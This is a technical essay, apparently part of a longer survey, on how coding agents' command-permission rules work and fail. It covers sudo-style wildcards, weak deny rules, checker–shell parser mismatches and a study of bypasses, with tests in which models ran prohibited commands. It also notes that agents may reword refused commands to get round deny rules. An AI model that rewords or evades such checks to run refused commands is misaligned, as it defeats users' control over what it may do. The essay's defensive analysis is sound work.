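In a sudo rule, an asterisk in the command's path does not match a slash, so `/usr/bin/*` covers `/usr/bin/who` but not programs in a subdirectory. An asterisk in the arguments matches slashes and spaces too, because sudo joins the arguments into a single string before comparing them. Joining them loses the boundaries between arguments that the user's shell had already determined.

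One example in the manual is a rule that lets operators read the system log with `/bin/cat /var/log/messages*`. The administrator presumably added the asterisk for older copies of the log, such as `messages.1`. But the asterisk also matches a space and the name of a second file, so an operator can read any file on the machine, including the one that stores password hashes.

Sudo (2022), a post on the project's blog, describes a similar accident with `passwd`, the program that changes passwords. One rule used an asterisk to let a user reset other people's passwords, and a second refused the exact command for resetting root's. The asterisk also matched options typed after the account name, so the user could still lock root's account.

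Newer versions of sudo can avoid this with regular expressions, patterns that can specify which characters may appear and how often (Miller, 2022, *sudo 1.9.10 released*). Sudo's blog shows a rule for log files with the pattern `^/var/log/[a-zA-Z0-9]+$`, which permits one file name made of letters and digits. The pattern rejects a second file name and any path that uses dots to leave the directory. It also rejects `messages.1` because of its dot, so some legitimate requests fail.

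Regular expressions are also hard to read. The blog's author dislikes them and says you may not understand one the day after you wrote it. An administrator has time to test a pattern, but a person answering an agent's prompt is in the middle of other work. For anything complicated, the manual recommends processing the arguments in a separate script instead of the sudoers file.

Even simple patterns surprise people. Woodward, in *fuzzy command acceptance?*, a message to the sudo users' mailing list, wanted to require one argument and allow others after it. An asterisk directly after the required argument let users add characters to that argument, but a space before the asterisk forced them to type a space even when they had nothing to add. In *A question on the same formatted glob, working differently between users*, Miller (2023), who maintains sudo, addressed the opposite surprise. An administrator's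 rule with a space and an asterisk after a script's name also covered the script with no arguments. Miller explained that sudo compares the command and its arguments as separate strings.

### Taking commands away from "all"

An administrator can also permit every command with `ALL` and then exclude some with `!`. The manual's example permits `ALL` except the shells and `su`, a program for switching to another user. The manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best". A user who may run everything else can get around the exclusion by copying a shell to a file with a new name or by starting one from inside a text editor.

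A longer list of exclusions wouldn't fix this. The administrator is trying to prevent an unrestricted session as root, but the exclusions cover only particular programs. Someone who can run every other program as root can start such a session in too many ways to list, including by writing a new program.

### Three designs for agents

Claude Code's rules are the closest to sudoers. According to Anthropic's documentation, an asterisk matches any text, including spaces, and everything before the first asterisk must match as written. `git log *` covers `git log` with any arguments, and `git *` covers every git command. Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand, the word, such as `log`, that determines what git does. In `git * main`, the asterisk is in the subcommand's place, so it matches any subcommand and any options before it, including one that makes git run another program.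 Claude Code warns about allow rules like this at startup.

The space before an asterisk matters in Claude Code, as it did for Woodward. `ls*` also matches `lsof`, an unrelated program, but `ls *` does not. Claude Code avoids Woodward's difficulty by letting a space and asterisk at the end of a rule also match the bare command, so `ls *` matches `ls` with or without arguments.

Codex compares whole words instead of characters, so a rule for `ls` can't cover `lsof`. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the pattern for viewing a pull request (a proposed change to a project) with GitHub's `gh` program as a list of three words, `["gh", "pr", "view"]`. A command matches if its argument list begins with those words. Any position in the pattern can hold alternatives, such as `["view", "list"]` in third place. Because a matching command can have more arguments after those words, a Codex rule for `cat` and one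 log file would presumably still cover that command with a second file name added, as the sudoers rule did.

Codex rules can also include tests. The author lists some commands that should match and some that shouldn't, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. Someone who wrote `["git"]` but meant `["git", "status"]` would discover the mistake at that point if they had listed `git push` as a command that shouldn't match. The tests catch only mistakes that the author thought to test for, but the other two designs have no such tests.

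An overly broad allow rule can also do more harm in Codex, because allow rules let matching commands run both outside the sandbox and without a prompt.

OpenCode, an open-source agent, stores text patterns much like Claude Code's, but it has an explicit method for deciding how many words to keep when a person answers "always". Barbaste and colleagues found that it uses a table of about 130 entries, which a language model generated. The commit that added the table, OpenCode's *core*, includes the prompt for that model. The prompt asks how many words make up the "human-understandable command" and tells the model never to count options. These are some of the entries, with the rule that each would produce:

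| Example in the table | Words kept | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `rm file.txt` | 1 | `rm *` |
| `git checkout main` | 2 | `git checkout *` |
| `docker run nginx` | 2 | `docker run *` |
| `npm run dev` | 3 | `npm run dev *` |
| `aws s3 ls` | 3 | `aws s3 ls *` |

For programs missing from the table, the code in that first commit kept the whole command, which approves only that command and its extensions. But a test added alongside the code expected it to keep only the first word, which would approve everything the program can do.

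### From one command to a family

All three agents can turn a single approval into a prefix rule, and in each case the software chooses how broad the rule is. Claude Code, for example, can save `npm test *`. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, choosing "Allow always" for `git status --short` may save `git status *`. Codex sometimes proposes a prefix when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposal carefully.

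That choice works well for `git status`, since the other commands in the family also just report the repository's state. It works less well for `git checkout`, which switches branches when given a branch name but discards a file's uncommitted changes when given a file name. With `rm`, permission to delete one file becomes permission to delete any file the agent can reach. OpenCode's table can't distinguish these cases because it records how a program's commands are organised, not what they do.

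Claude Code's principle is to show everything that a lasting approval would allow. Some prompts therefore offer only a one-time approval. When a person approves several commands joined in one line, Claude Code also saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. For example, approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` doesn't need approval. When a person approves a file path, Claude Code stops any characters in it from acting as wildcards.

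This principle is good because it prevents a saved rule from being wider than the option the person chose. However, someone who reads `git checkout *` in the prompt may not know that the command can also discard changes. The principle also doesn't apply to rules that people write themselves in the settings.

The agents differ in where a saved rule applies. Claude Code limits it to the repository and OpenCode to the project, but Codex writes it to the user's own rules file, which presumably serves all of that user's projects. An approval for `make clean` saved in one project would then also let Codex run it in another project with a different Makefile. That fails the first of the four tests, which is the same words in a different workspace.

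### Whether the first words determine the action

Prefix rules rely on a command's first words to determine roughly what it will do. One problem is that the same action can begin with different words, since many programs accept options before the subcommand. A rule for `gh pr view` covers `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, although both display a pull request. OpenAI gives the second as its example of a command the rule shouldn't match.

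runok, a third-party rule checker, lets authors write such options into the pattern. Its rule `git [-C *] commit *` covers a commit with or without the option that selects another directory. This works for options the author knows about, so the author needs to know the program fairly well.

Patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments have the same problem. In Anthropic's example, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses fails to match if an option comes before the address, if the address begins with `https` instead of `http`, or if the command stores the address in a variable first. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and recommends its separate web-fetching tool, where a rule can specify a domain directly.

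The problem is more serious when commands that start with the same words can do different things. `find` usually just searches for files, but some of its options delete files or run other programs. Claude Code therefore doesn't let the rule `find *` cover those uses. It makes a similar exception for `watch`, which runs another command repeatedly.

Exceptions like these require someone at Anthropic to study the program. Claude Code has none for `devbox run`, which runs a command inside a development environment, so the rule `devbox run *` covers any command after `run`, including one that deletes files. Anthropic suggests including the inner command in the rule, as in `devbox run npm test`. No vendor can study and write exceptions for the scripts in a user's own project.

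The assumption is reasonable for a subcommand that does one job, such as `git status`. It is wrong for programs that take another command as an argument, such as `devbox`, and for programs that read their actions from a file, such as `npm` and `make`. A longer prefix helps with `devbox`, but not with `npm test`, which is already the full command and still runs whatever the file specifies.

### The rules people write

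Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, such as `python:*`, where `:*` means the same as a space and an asterisk. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

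The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule would have written one that allows nearly anything; in the second, about half of them would have, or roughly a quarter of all active users. Anthropic puts the growth at about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts.

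In the article, Anthropic argues for auto mode, which sets the broadest rules aside, so it had a reason to emphasise how loose people's rules are. But very broad rules are common even on the more generous reading, probably because narrow rules prevent too few prompts. An agent that writes a new Python script for every small job will rarely repeat a command, so a rule for one script is of little use, while a rule for `python` stops the prompts altogether.

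Any precise representation of approval has this problem. If it interrupts people too often, many will replace it with a rule that approves almost everything.

### Why a deny rule is harder to write

If an allow rule misses a command, the only result is an extra prompt, but a deny rule has to match every command that would have the unwanted effect, and nobody can list them all. The manual that Arch Linux publishes makes the same distinction for certain path patterns in sudoers. When such a pattern doesn't match another way of writing a path, the result is typically an inconvenience if the rule grants a privilege, but it can be a security problem if the rule takes one away.

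A deny rule is much more useful as an addition to narrow permissions than as the only limit on broad ones, because it can miss some forms of a command. Suppose a user denies `git push *` in Claude Code, and the agent proposes a push in a form that the rule doesn't match. If the user's allow rules cover only npm scripts and commits, Claude Code in manual mode will ask about the push. If the user has allowed `git *`, the push will run. Allowing `git *` and denying `git push *` is a small version of sudo's `ALL` with exclusions, and it is weak for the same reason.

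Claude Code partly compensates by applying allow and deny rules differently. According to Anthropic, a deny rule for `rm *` still applies if the command begins by setting any variable, while an allow rule applies only if the variable is on a list of ones known to be safe. File rules work similarly. When a path is a symbolic link (an entry that points to another file), an allow rule has to match both the link and its target, but a deny rule applies if it matches either.

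Refusing a request is in one way easier than allowing it, because a single bad feature can be enough reason to refuse. Claude Code can refuse to start a subagent because of one setting, such as the model the subagent would use. It has no allow rules based on a single setting, since one acceptable setting doesn't show that the whole request is safe.

A user can also deny the shell tool entirely, and Claude Code then removes it from the model's context. Rewording a command can't get around this rule, but a coding agent without a shell can't do much of its usual work.

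### Deny rules against honest mistakes

Anthropic warns that a deny rule isn't a security boundary. This matters most against an attacker, because an overeager or mistaken agent will probably write a command in its usual form, which the rule covers.

A force push, for example, overwrites the shared history on a server with the agent's version and can erase other people's commits. An agent might reasonably try one after the server rejects an ordinary push. In runok's example, a deny rule blocks the two usual spellings of the force option and directs the agent to `--force-with-lease` instead, which is meant to avoid overwriting work somebody else has pushed in the meantime. OpenAI also recommends naming an alternative in the explanation attached to a forbidden command.

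Suggesting an alternative saves time and also gives the agent another way to finish its task after a refusal. Without one, the agent may reword the refused command, even if it has no hostile purpose, and the deny rule is no better at catching its rewording than an attacker's.

Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a list of twelve patterns for actions such as formatting a disk or shutting the machine down, and refuses them even in the mode that approves everything else. Such a list will cause few needless refusals, since hardly anyone wants a coding agent to format a disk. A determined attacker could get around it, but it is worth having as long as nobody relies on it to stop one. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for that purpose.

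Zed's *tool permissions*, the documentation for another code editor with an agent, shows how a deny rule can catch more of the commands it is meant to block. Its rules are regular expressions, and the pattern `\brm\b` matches `rm` as a separate word. If Zed applies the pattern to the whole command, as the example suggests, it would catch `rm` anywhere in the command, not only at the start. It would presumably also catch a commit message that mentions `rm`. Such false matches are often acceptable in a deny rule, although an agent that runs into them repeatedly will waste time rewording harmless commands.

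### Cursor's lists

Cursor, another code editor with an agent, has offered users both an allowlist and a denylist. According to Docker, the container software company, Cursor's documentation now describes the allowlist as best-effort and warns that it can be bypassed. Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor planned to retire the denylist in its next release.

The warning about the allowlist is more surprising, because an allowlist is safe when it misses a command. But it also depends on the commands it matches doing what their names suggest, and a program's settings can change what a command does without changing its text.

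Users also found the lists confusing. In *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user had added `git` to the allowlist, but the editor still showed a prompt for `git log`. The user couldn't tell whether an entry referred to the program or the whole command line, and so had saved an approval without knowing what it covered.

Cursor now relies mainly on a sandbox instead. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, the agent by default runs commands in a sandbox limited to the workspace, without asking the user for approval. The reply also warns that the sandbox restricts little if the user opens the machine's entire file system as the workspace.

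### When rules disagree

Two rules can match the same command and call for different decisions, so the software needs an order of precedence. In sudoers the last matching rule wins, even if an earlier one is more specific. OpenCode works the same way, so its users write the general rule first and the exceptions after it. OpenCode gives this example:

1. Ask about every shell command.
2. Allow `git status *`.
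3. Allow `git diff *`.
4. Deny `git push *`.

With this order, the agent can check the repository freely but can't push. If someone moved the first rule to the end, OpenCode would ask about every command, and a person could approve a push that the list was meant to forbid.

Claude Code always checks deny rules first and allow rules last, so the order in which they are listed doesn't matter. Codex applies the strictest decision among the matching rules, which has the same effect. Zed likewise checks rules that require confirmation before rules that allow, and uses its defaults only if no pattern matches.

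Checking deny rules first makes some policies awkward to write. A user of Claude Code can't deny `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud services, and make an exception for `aws s3 ls`. They have to allow `aws s3 ls` and either let the other commands trigger prompts or write separate deny rules for the ones they want to forbid. But checking deny rules first also means that nobody can weaken one by adding an allow rule, wherever they add it. This is useful when rules come from several sources, which may include an employer, a repository, and the user's own answers to prompts.

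The ask category is useful for commands that are sometimes appropriate. A user can allow `git *` but put `git push *` under ask, and decide about each push. Like a deny rule, an ask rule can miss a differently worded command, and here the broad allow rule would let that command run.

Under OpenCode's last-match rule, a newly saved approval could override an older refusal. To prevent this, OpenCode never lets saved approvals override a deny rule in the configuration. It also applies *policies* after all the other rules. A policy can change "allow" or "ask" to "deny" but can never grant permission. An organisation can use one to block `sudo *` whatever a repository's own settings permit.

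Claude Code allows the opposite kind of exception for files. A user can block it from reading any file whose name ends in `.env`, where projects often keep passwords, and then exempt `sample.env`. According to Anthropic, the exemption affects only rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't lift an employer's restriction.

However, a Claude Code *mod*, a kind of extension that the user installs, can approve an action that a deny rule refuses. This applies if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a team or enterprise account. Someone relying on deny rules therefore also has to know which mods are installed.

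The software also needs a default for commands that no rule matches. In manual mode, Claude Code asks about most of them. By default, OpenCode allows every agent to take any action except reading certain `.env` files, which it asks about. Unless the user adds a rule to ask about shell commands, as in the example above, OpenCode will run a command that a deny rule misses without a prompt.

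## Matching the parsed structure of a command

A prefix rule checks only the beginning of a line, but one shell line can contain several commands. If an agent compared only characters, a rule for `git add *` would also match `git add . && rm -rf /`, which stages the project's changes and then tries to delete every file on the machine. Most coding agents therefore parse the line first and apply their saved rules to each command in it.

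### Judging each command separately

A *syntax tree* is a parser's account of a command's structure: its separate commands, their words and the operators joining them. For the line above, it looks like this:

```
&&   (run the second command if the first succeeds)
├──  git  add  .
└──  rm  -rf  /
```

OpenAI's documentation for Codex uses the line `git add . && rm -rf /` as an example. The agent runs the line through a shell, so the argument list is `["bash", "-lc", "git add . && rm -rf /"]`, where `-lc` makes Bash run the text after it as a script. A rule for `git add` can't match this list because it begins with `bash`. Codex therefore parses the script into two argument lists, `["git", "add", "."]` and `["rm", "-rf", "/"]`, compares each with the saved rules and applies the strictest result. If the user has allowed `git add` but not `rm`, Codex doesn't run the line automatically.

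Claude Code works on the same principle but recognises a few more separators, including a line break and the single `&` that runs a command in the background. *Manage approvals and permissions*, in Microsoft's VS Code documentation, describes a similar default. A line runs without a prompt only if every command in it matches a rule that approves it and none matches a rule that requires approval. Users can also write a rule for a whole line when they want to approve a combination of commands as a unit.

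Judging commands one at a time can miss dangers that come from combining them. A download program and an interpreter may each be acceptable, but piping the first into the second runs code from the internet that nobody has read. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source agent, has a named check on the parsed command for fetching something and executing it. If its risk checks produce different ratings, OpenHands uses the highest, and it counts a check that breaks as high risk.

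A tree also makes it easier to find the file names in a command. OpenCode works out where the paths in file-handling commands lead, and asks the user for approval if one leads outside the project.

### Lines that a checker can't split

Codex splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the line contains a redirection, variable, wildcard, command substitution or loop, Codex treats the whole line as a single run of `bash` with one long argument.

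Suppose a user has allowed both `git add` and `npm test`, and the agent proposes `git add . && npm test > results.txt`. Because the line contains a redirection, Codex doesn't split it into separate commands. It checks the rules against a single argument list that begins with `bash`, so neither rule matches, even though the user's approvals arguably cover both commands.

This is a cautious way to apply allow rules, but it works less well for rules that forbid commands. A rule forbidding `rm` presumably doesn't match an undivided script that contains `rm`, so Codex would treat the script like any other unmatched command. An allow rule for `bash` would cover every undivided script, making it about as broad as the interpreter rules that many Claude Code users have written.

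Claude Code interprets more of the shell language. According to Anthropic, its deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside a substitution, a subshell or the body of a loop. An ask rule for `git clean *` therefore produces a prompt for `echo "$(git clean -f)"`. If a command redirects its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against its rules for editing files, so a rule that allows `git commit *` doesn't by itself let the agent write the commit's output to a file.

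Claude Code normally runs read-only commands without a prompt, but a command loses that exemption if Claude Code can't parse all of it. Any command over 10,000 characters needs approval because it is too long to analyze. If a line ends with `&&` and nothing follows, Claude Code doesn't split the line when matching it against allow rules.

Codex's approach leaves less for the parser to get wrong, but it asks people to approve ordinary command lines. Claude Code's approach avoids some of those prompts and makes deny rules apply more widely, but its checker has to interpret much more shell syntax correctly.

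In VS Code's documentation, Microsoft calls automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". It warns that the parser may not identify every command in a line and that detection of file writes is limited. VS Code also parses zsh and fish commands with the grammar for Bash, although the syntax of those shells differs.

### The shell reads the text again

After the checker has parsed a line and allowed it, the agent normally hands the original text to a shell, which parses it from the beginning. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, describes the checker's decision on a text $s$ as

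$$\delta_G(s) = \mathrm{rules}_G(\mathrm{parse}_G(s))$$

where $G$ is the checker and the result is to allow, ask or deny. If the result is to allow, the shell receives $s$ and not $\mathrm{parse}_G(s)$. The software has compared the person's saved approvals only with the commands that the checker found. If the shell finds a different command in the same text, no approval covers it. This difference between the two readings is a *parser mismatch*.

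The problem predates coding agents and belongs to language-theoretic security, a field that treats many security flaws as failures to define and check a program's input. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to find such flaws by comparing the trees that two parsers build. The field's main advice, given in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues), is to define acceptable input with a grammar, keep the grammar as simple as possible, and check the whole input before acting on any of it.

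One example closely resembles a coding agent's checker. Android used one component to verify the signature on an app's package and another to install the app. The two interpreted the package's format differently, so an attacker could have one set of contents verified and a different set installed. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

Flaws like this are hard to find by inspecting either part because, as Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, each may look free of bugs on its own. There is also no algorithm that can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars (a common way to define languages with nested structure), whether the two describe the same language. Such an algorithm does exist for a simpler class, the deterministic context-free grammars, so Momot and colleagues advise designers to keep input formats within that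 class.

A shell starts running a script before it has parsed all of it. This complicates the approach that Android's remedy suggests, which is to have an agent's checker use the shell's own parser.

### Why shell text is hard to parse in advance

A shell alternates between reading text and running it, and what it has already run can change how it reads the rest. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) gives an example script that runs some program and then defines the alias `x`, which stands for `ls` if the program succeeds and for nothing otherwise. A later line begins with `x for i in a b`. If `x` stands for `ls`, `for` is an ordinary argument, but if `x` stands for nothing, `for` starts a loop. To parse that line in advance, a checker would have to know whether an arbitrary program will succeed, which is impossible in general.

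The same paper describes more ordinary difficulties. A line break has four different meanings depending on where it appears. The command `eval` joins its arguments into a new command and runs it, so the command that runs may not appear anywhere in the text.

*Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016), from a project called Oils that is building a stricter shell, explains a further problem specific to Bash. The entries in a Bash array can have either numbers or text labels. In `array[b+2]=c`, the part in brackets is arithmetic if the array is numbered and a label if it isn't. Anything earlier in the script can determine which kind of array it is. Oils requires quotation marks around labels so that it can parse a script before running it, which means some existing scripts need small changes.

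A checker has to match the particular shell on the user's machine, because no single reading of a command is correct for every shell. A Bash grammar, for example, doesn't match zsh. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents a formal model of the shell and compares it with seven existing shells. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, uses the word "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times in the parts that concern the shell. The shells disagreed with one another on a number of points, and the comparison revealed bugs in several of them and in the standard.

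Even a correct parse tree doesn't show what the shell will produce when it expands variables and wildcards. Greenberg and Blatt mention a script from the games platform Steam that accidentally wiped people's hard drives because its author had misunderstood expansion.

These difficulties rarely matter for ordinary text. The parser that Jeannerod and colleagues built could produce a tree for 99.9% of 31,521 scripts from Debian, a Linux distribution, though this doesn't guarantee that a shell would read those scripts the same way. Still, a good parser will probably handle nearly everything that an overeager or mistaken agent writes. But an attacker, unlike the people who wrote the Debian scripts, has a reason to confuse the parser.

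### What happened when Li compared checkers with Bash

*ParseGap*, a study from November 2026, measures how far production checkers diverge from Bash. Li ran each test command through a coding agent's unmodified checker, and separately through Bash 5.2 in an isolated container. Monitoring software recorded which programs the command started and which files it changed. A test failed if the checker allowed a command that had an effect the policy prohibited. This criterion resembles the second half of Wang's definition of coverage, but it uses a written policy instead of what a person had permitted.

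The main policy was read-only. It allowed 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, six git subcommands that only display information, and restricted forms of `find` and `sed`. It prohibited any lasting change to a file and any program not on the list. Li tested eight agents with 4,174 commands that had a prohibited effect when Bash ran them. Some reproduced published flaws, but most were systematic combinations of shell syntax or random variations on known attacks.

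The study traced the failures to 17 root causes:

| What goes wrong | Root causes |
|---|---|
| The checker and the shell read the text differently | 7 |
| A permitted program has a prohibited effect through its arguments, environment or redirections | 5 |
| Approval removes the sandbox, or a danger check misses harmful commands | 2 |
| A saved rule overrides another check's request to ask the person | 1 |
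| An unattended mode permits the action by default | 2 |

The last row describes documented defaults, so Li counts only the other 15 as defects. Li reported the new defects to the vendors and maintainers on 22 November 2026 and withheld the exact inputs that trigger unpatched flaws.

Vendors had already published many similar problems. Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about bypassing shell approval, so these flaws are common enough for anyone who designs a checker to expect them. Ten mainstream agents accounted for 58, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for the other 113. OpenClaw's higher count doesn't show that it is less safe, because projects differ in how closely people examine them and how readily they publish advisories.

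#### Parsing errors

The results differ greatly depending on whether the checker builds a syntax tree. Six of the eight checkers build one, though in one of the six a saved rule could override a warning from the parser-based check. The other two split the text into tokens or match it against patterns.

| Kind of checker | Allowed, of 405 syntax combinations | Allowed, of 968 attack commands from templates | Allowed, of 55 misuses of permitted programs |
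|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or patterns (two agents) | 44–56% | 43–46% | 41–44 |
| Syntax tree (five agents) | 1.5–4% | 1–9% | 9–41 |
| Syntax tree, with rules that can override it (one agent) | 55% | 43% | 47 |

The checkers also differ in other ways, so the tree may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large, and it supports parsing commands properly rather than matching patterns. The agent in the last row shows that a good parser doesn't help if a later step discards its result.

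A defect in a shared parser can also affect every agent that uses it. Li found one defect in a parsing library that hid a second command from two agents' checkers. Deny rules gave no protection because the checkers never received the second command.

Li also retested the 968 attack commands under a policy that grants broad permissions and lists exclusions. Six of the eight checkers allowed more of the commands than before, with the share allowed rising from 1–46% to 7–87%. The other two allowed the same number. The sudoers manual warns of the same weakness when an administrator allows `ALL` and subtracts a few commands.

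#### Permitted programs with unapproved effects

The 55 cases in the last column used only programs that the policy permitted, so a checker could parse a command exactly as Bash did and still wrongly allow it. Li drew the cases from the programs' manuals, which describe how an inspection program can write to a file or start another program. A setting placed before the command on the same line can have similar effects. The checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55 cases.

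One agent had hand-written restrictions for 15 programs and still allowed 20 cases. Its developers had tried to list dangerous uses, which has the same problem as any deny rule.

Stricter checkers did better here, but they also interrupted more. Li tested them on 161 ordinary read-only commands and 316 commands that weren't read-only. Among the checkers using the same policy, every one that asked about fewer than 4% of the read-only commands also allowed between 12 and 53 of the others. The two that allowed only 2 of the others asked about 17% and 23% of the read-only commands.

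#### Approvals that removed confinement

In one agent, a saved rule that allowed a command also turned off the sandbox for it. None of the 55 misuses left a lasting change to any file when the read-only sandbox was on, but with the saved rules, the agent would have run 39 of them outside the sandbox. Li derived the 39 from the checker's decisions and confirmed in ten live runs that the sandbox was off.

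This is arguably the most avoidable of the failures. A person who allows a command to run without a prompt may still want limits on what it can do.

#### Tests with a model in charge

Li also ran the agents with two recent models, using prompts that directly requested the test commands. In trials where the user's rules should have restricted the agent, the prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 with one model and 24 of 33 with the other. In six of the second model's other nine trials, the model's refusal, not the agent's checker, prevented the effect.

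These trials confirm that the flaws can be exploited in the complete products. Li asked for the commands directly, so the trials don't show how often a prompt injection would produce such a command in normal use.

### ShellPlan: running what the checker parsed

Li's proposed remedy, ShellPlan, parses the command once and runs the result itself, so no shell reads the text again. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash. Within that subset, it turns each command into a structure

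$$c = \langle A,\ w_0 w_1 \cdots w_n,\ R \rangle$$

where $A$ holds any variable settings placed before the command, $w_0$ is the program, the other $w$'s are its arguments and $R$ lists the redirections. The whole plan consists of such commands and the operators that join them. If the text contains anything outside the subset, ShellPlan refers it to a person.

For `wc -l *.py`, which counts the lines in Python files, the process would go like this:

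1. ShellPlan parses the text into one command with the program `wc`, the option `-l` and a wildcard.
2. It checks that the policy permits `wc` and that `-l` is among the options its specification for `wc` accepts.
3. It replaces the wildcard with the matching file names and checks the completed argument list again. If `wc` would treat one of the names as an option, this second check applies to it.
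4. It confirms that the file for `wc` lies outside the workspace, then starts it directly with the system call execve.

Codex has to leave a line unsplit if it contains a wildcard, because Bash will expand the wildcard after the check. ShellPlan can accept many wildcards, variables and substitutions because it expands them itself and has the final arguments before the program starts.

The second step deals with the 55 misuses. For about 20 common programs, ShellPlan has a specification of the permitted options and, where it matters, how many file names the program may receive. It refers anything else to a person. Whoever writes a specification therefore only has to describe the safe options correctly, without thinking of every dangerous one.

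An earlier version of ShellPlan parsed the command only once but had no specifications for arguments, and it still allowed 32 of the 55 misuses. Removing the parser mismatch isn't enough, because the checker also needs specifications of what programs do with their arguments.

ShellPlan also checks one part of the workspace that can change what a command does, the repository's git configuration. It starts git only if every setting is on a list of acceptable ones. That list excludes settings for hooks and other ways to make git start a program. But the specifications cover only six git subcommands that report information, so they wouldn't cover the commit in Wang's experiment.

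Li proves that if ShellPlan rejects a plan, none of the plan's commands run, and that no part of an accepted command's text reaches a shell. Li also proves limits on which programs can start and which files can change. This second proof applies only to programs with a specification, and it depends on assumptions about how those programs behave.

### How well ShellPlan works

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack commands. This result warrants some caution because Li built both the attacks and the defence. Li also reviewed successive versions of the code and tested them against new attacks, finding 14 security flaws in the first two rounds. In the third, Li found one unresolved case, which involved writing to a repository's internal files under a policy that allowed changes to the workspace.

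Li gave each of ten models 9 attack tasks and 10 ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a checker and in none with ShellPlan. The models completed the ordinary tasks in 93 of 100 runs without a checker and in 74 with ShellPlan.

The losses were mostly among smaller models. The six strongest models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks with ShellPlan, as they had without it. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40 ordinary tasks with ShellPlan, down from 33 without it. Four of the ten ordinary tasks were written to request shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and stronger models were better at finding another way to do the work.

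No person was available to approve anything in these tests, so each command that ShellPlan referred to a person failed. This happened 101 times across 54 ordinary runs. In normal use, a person could approve many of these commands but would have to answer extra prompts.

The number of prompts could be much higher with some agents. Li replayed recorded work from two sources. ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps from the first. It accepted none of the 108 from the second, because that agent began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li thinks a later version could keep track of the directory. With the current version, a user of the second agent would face a prompt for every command and would probably turn ShellPlan off.

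Running commands without a shell also requires reproducing the shell's behavior correctly. On the first set of recorded work, ShellPlan's output and exit status matched Bash's in all 343 comparisons. On a separate collection of commands, Li found one case where ShellPlan printed the wrong text. Such a mismatch can cause errors in the agent's work, but it can't cause an unchecked command to run, because ShellPlan runs the same command it checked.

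### What ShellPlan assumes and leaves out

ShellPlan trusts everything outside the workspace, including the installed programs, the user's configuration and the environment variables it inherits. An attacker may control the files in the workspace and any text the agent reads. If the PATH variable was already unsafe when the session began, ShellPlan's guarantees do not hold.

It also assumes that the specifications describe the programs accurately. Li tested 1,213 options and found no case where a specification was wrong about whether an option takes a value. Li also tried 85 permitted git settings in 765 runs, and none started an unexpected program. These checks used particular versions of each program, so somebody would have to repeat them as the programs change.

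The guarantee doesn't cover reading confidential files. ShellPlan can permit a command that displays a file from anywhere on the machine, including one that contains passwords, and Li's tests wouldn't count this as a failure. This omission is serious for a coding agent because the command's output goes to the model, and a prompt injection could then try to make the model send the contents elsewhere. Li also excludes attacks that only exhaust the machine's resources.

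The guarantee doesn't cover programs without a specification either, even if the user's policy allows them. These include `make`, `npm` and pytest, which runs Python tests. When Li's policy allowed pytest, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan accepted had effects outside the policy, all caused by pytest. ShellPlan can determine exactly which arguments pytest receives, but pytest then runs whatever code the project contains.

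## Approving a program: application allowlists and restricted shells

The first word of `git status` is only a name, however carefully a checker parses the command, and in Wang's same-name test an approved name led to a substitute program. An approval can avoid this by identifying the program itself. Companies have long done this on Windows computers, and Unix administrators have tried related methods with restricted shells and sudo. These methods can identify a program quite reliably, but knowing which program will run often isn't enough to know what it will do.

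### Identifying a program

An *application allowlist* (older sources say "whitelist") lists the programs that may run on a computer, and the operating system blocks all others. Antivirus software instead blocks known malware and permits everything else. An allowlist can therefore stop malware that nobody has seen before.

Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, compare the ways to identify a program on such a list. They wrote the guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These are the main methods:

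- A *path* is the file's location, such as `/usr/bin/git`. A path rule can also cover every program in a folder.
- A *publisher's signature* is a code that the publisher computes from the file with a secret key. Anyone can check it to confirm who released the file and that nobody has changed it since.
- A *cryptographic hash* is a digest of the file's contents.

They differ in what they survive:

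| How the list identifies the program | Someone renames or moves the file | The publisher releases an update | Someone replaces the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Refused, unless the file stays in an allowed folder | Still allowed | The replacement can run |
| Publisher's signature | Still allowed | Still allowed | Refused, unless the same publisher signed the replacement |
| Hash | Still allowed | Refused until someone adds the new hash | Refused |

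A file name without its location is weaker than any of these. Sedgewick and colleagues advise against using it alone, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common program. Yet a coding agent's rule for `git *` normally relies only on a name in the command's text.

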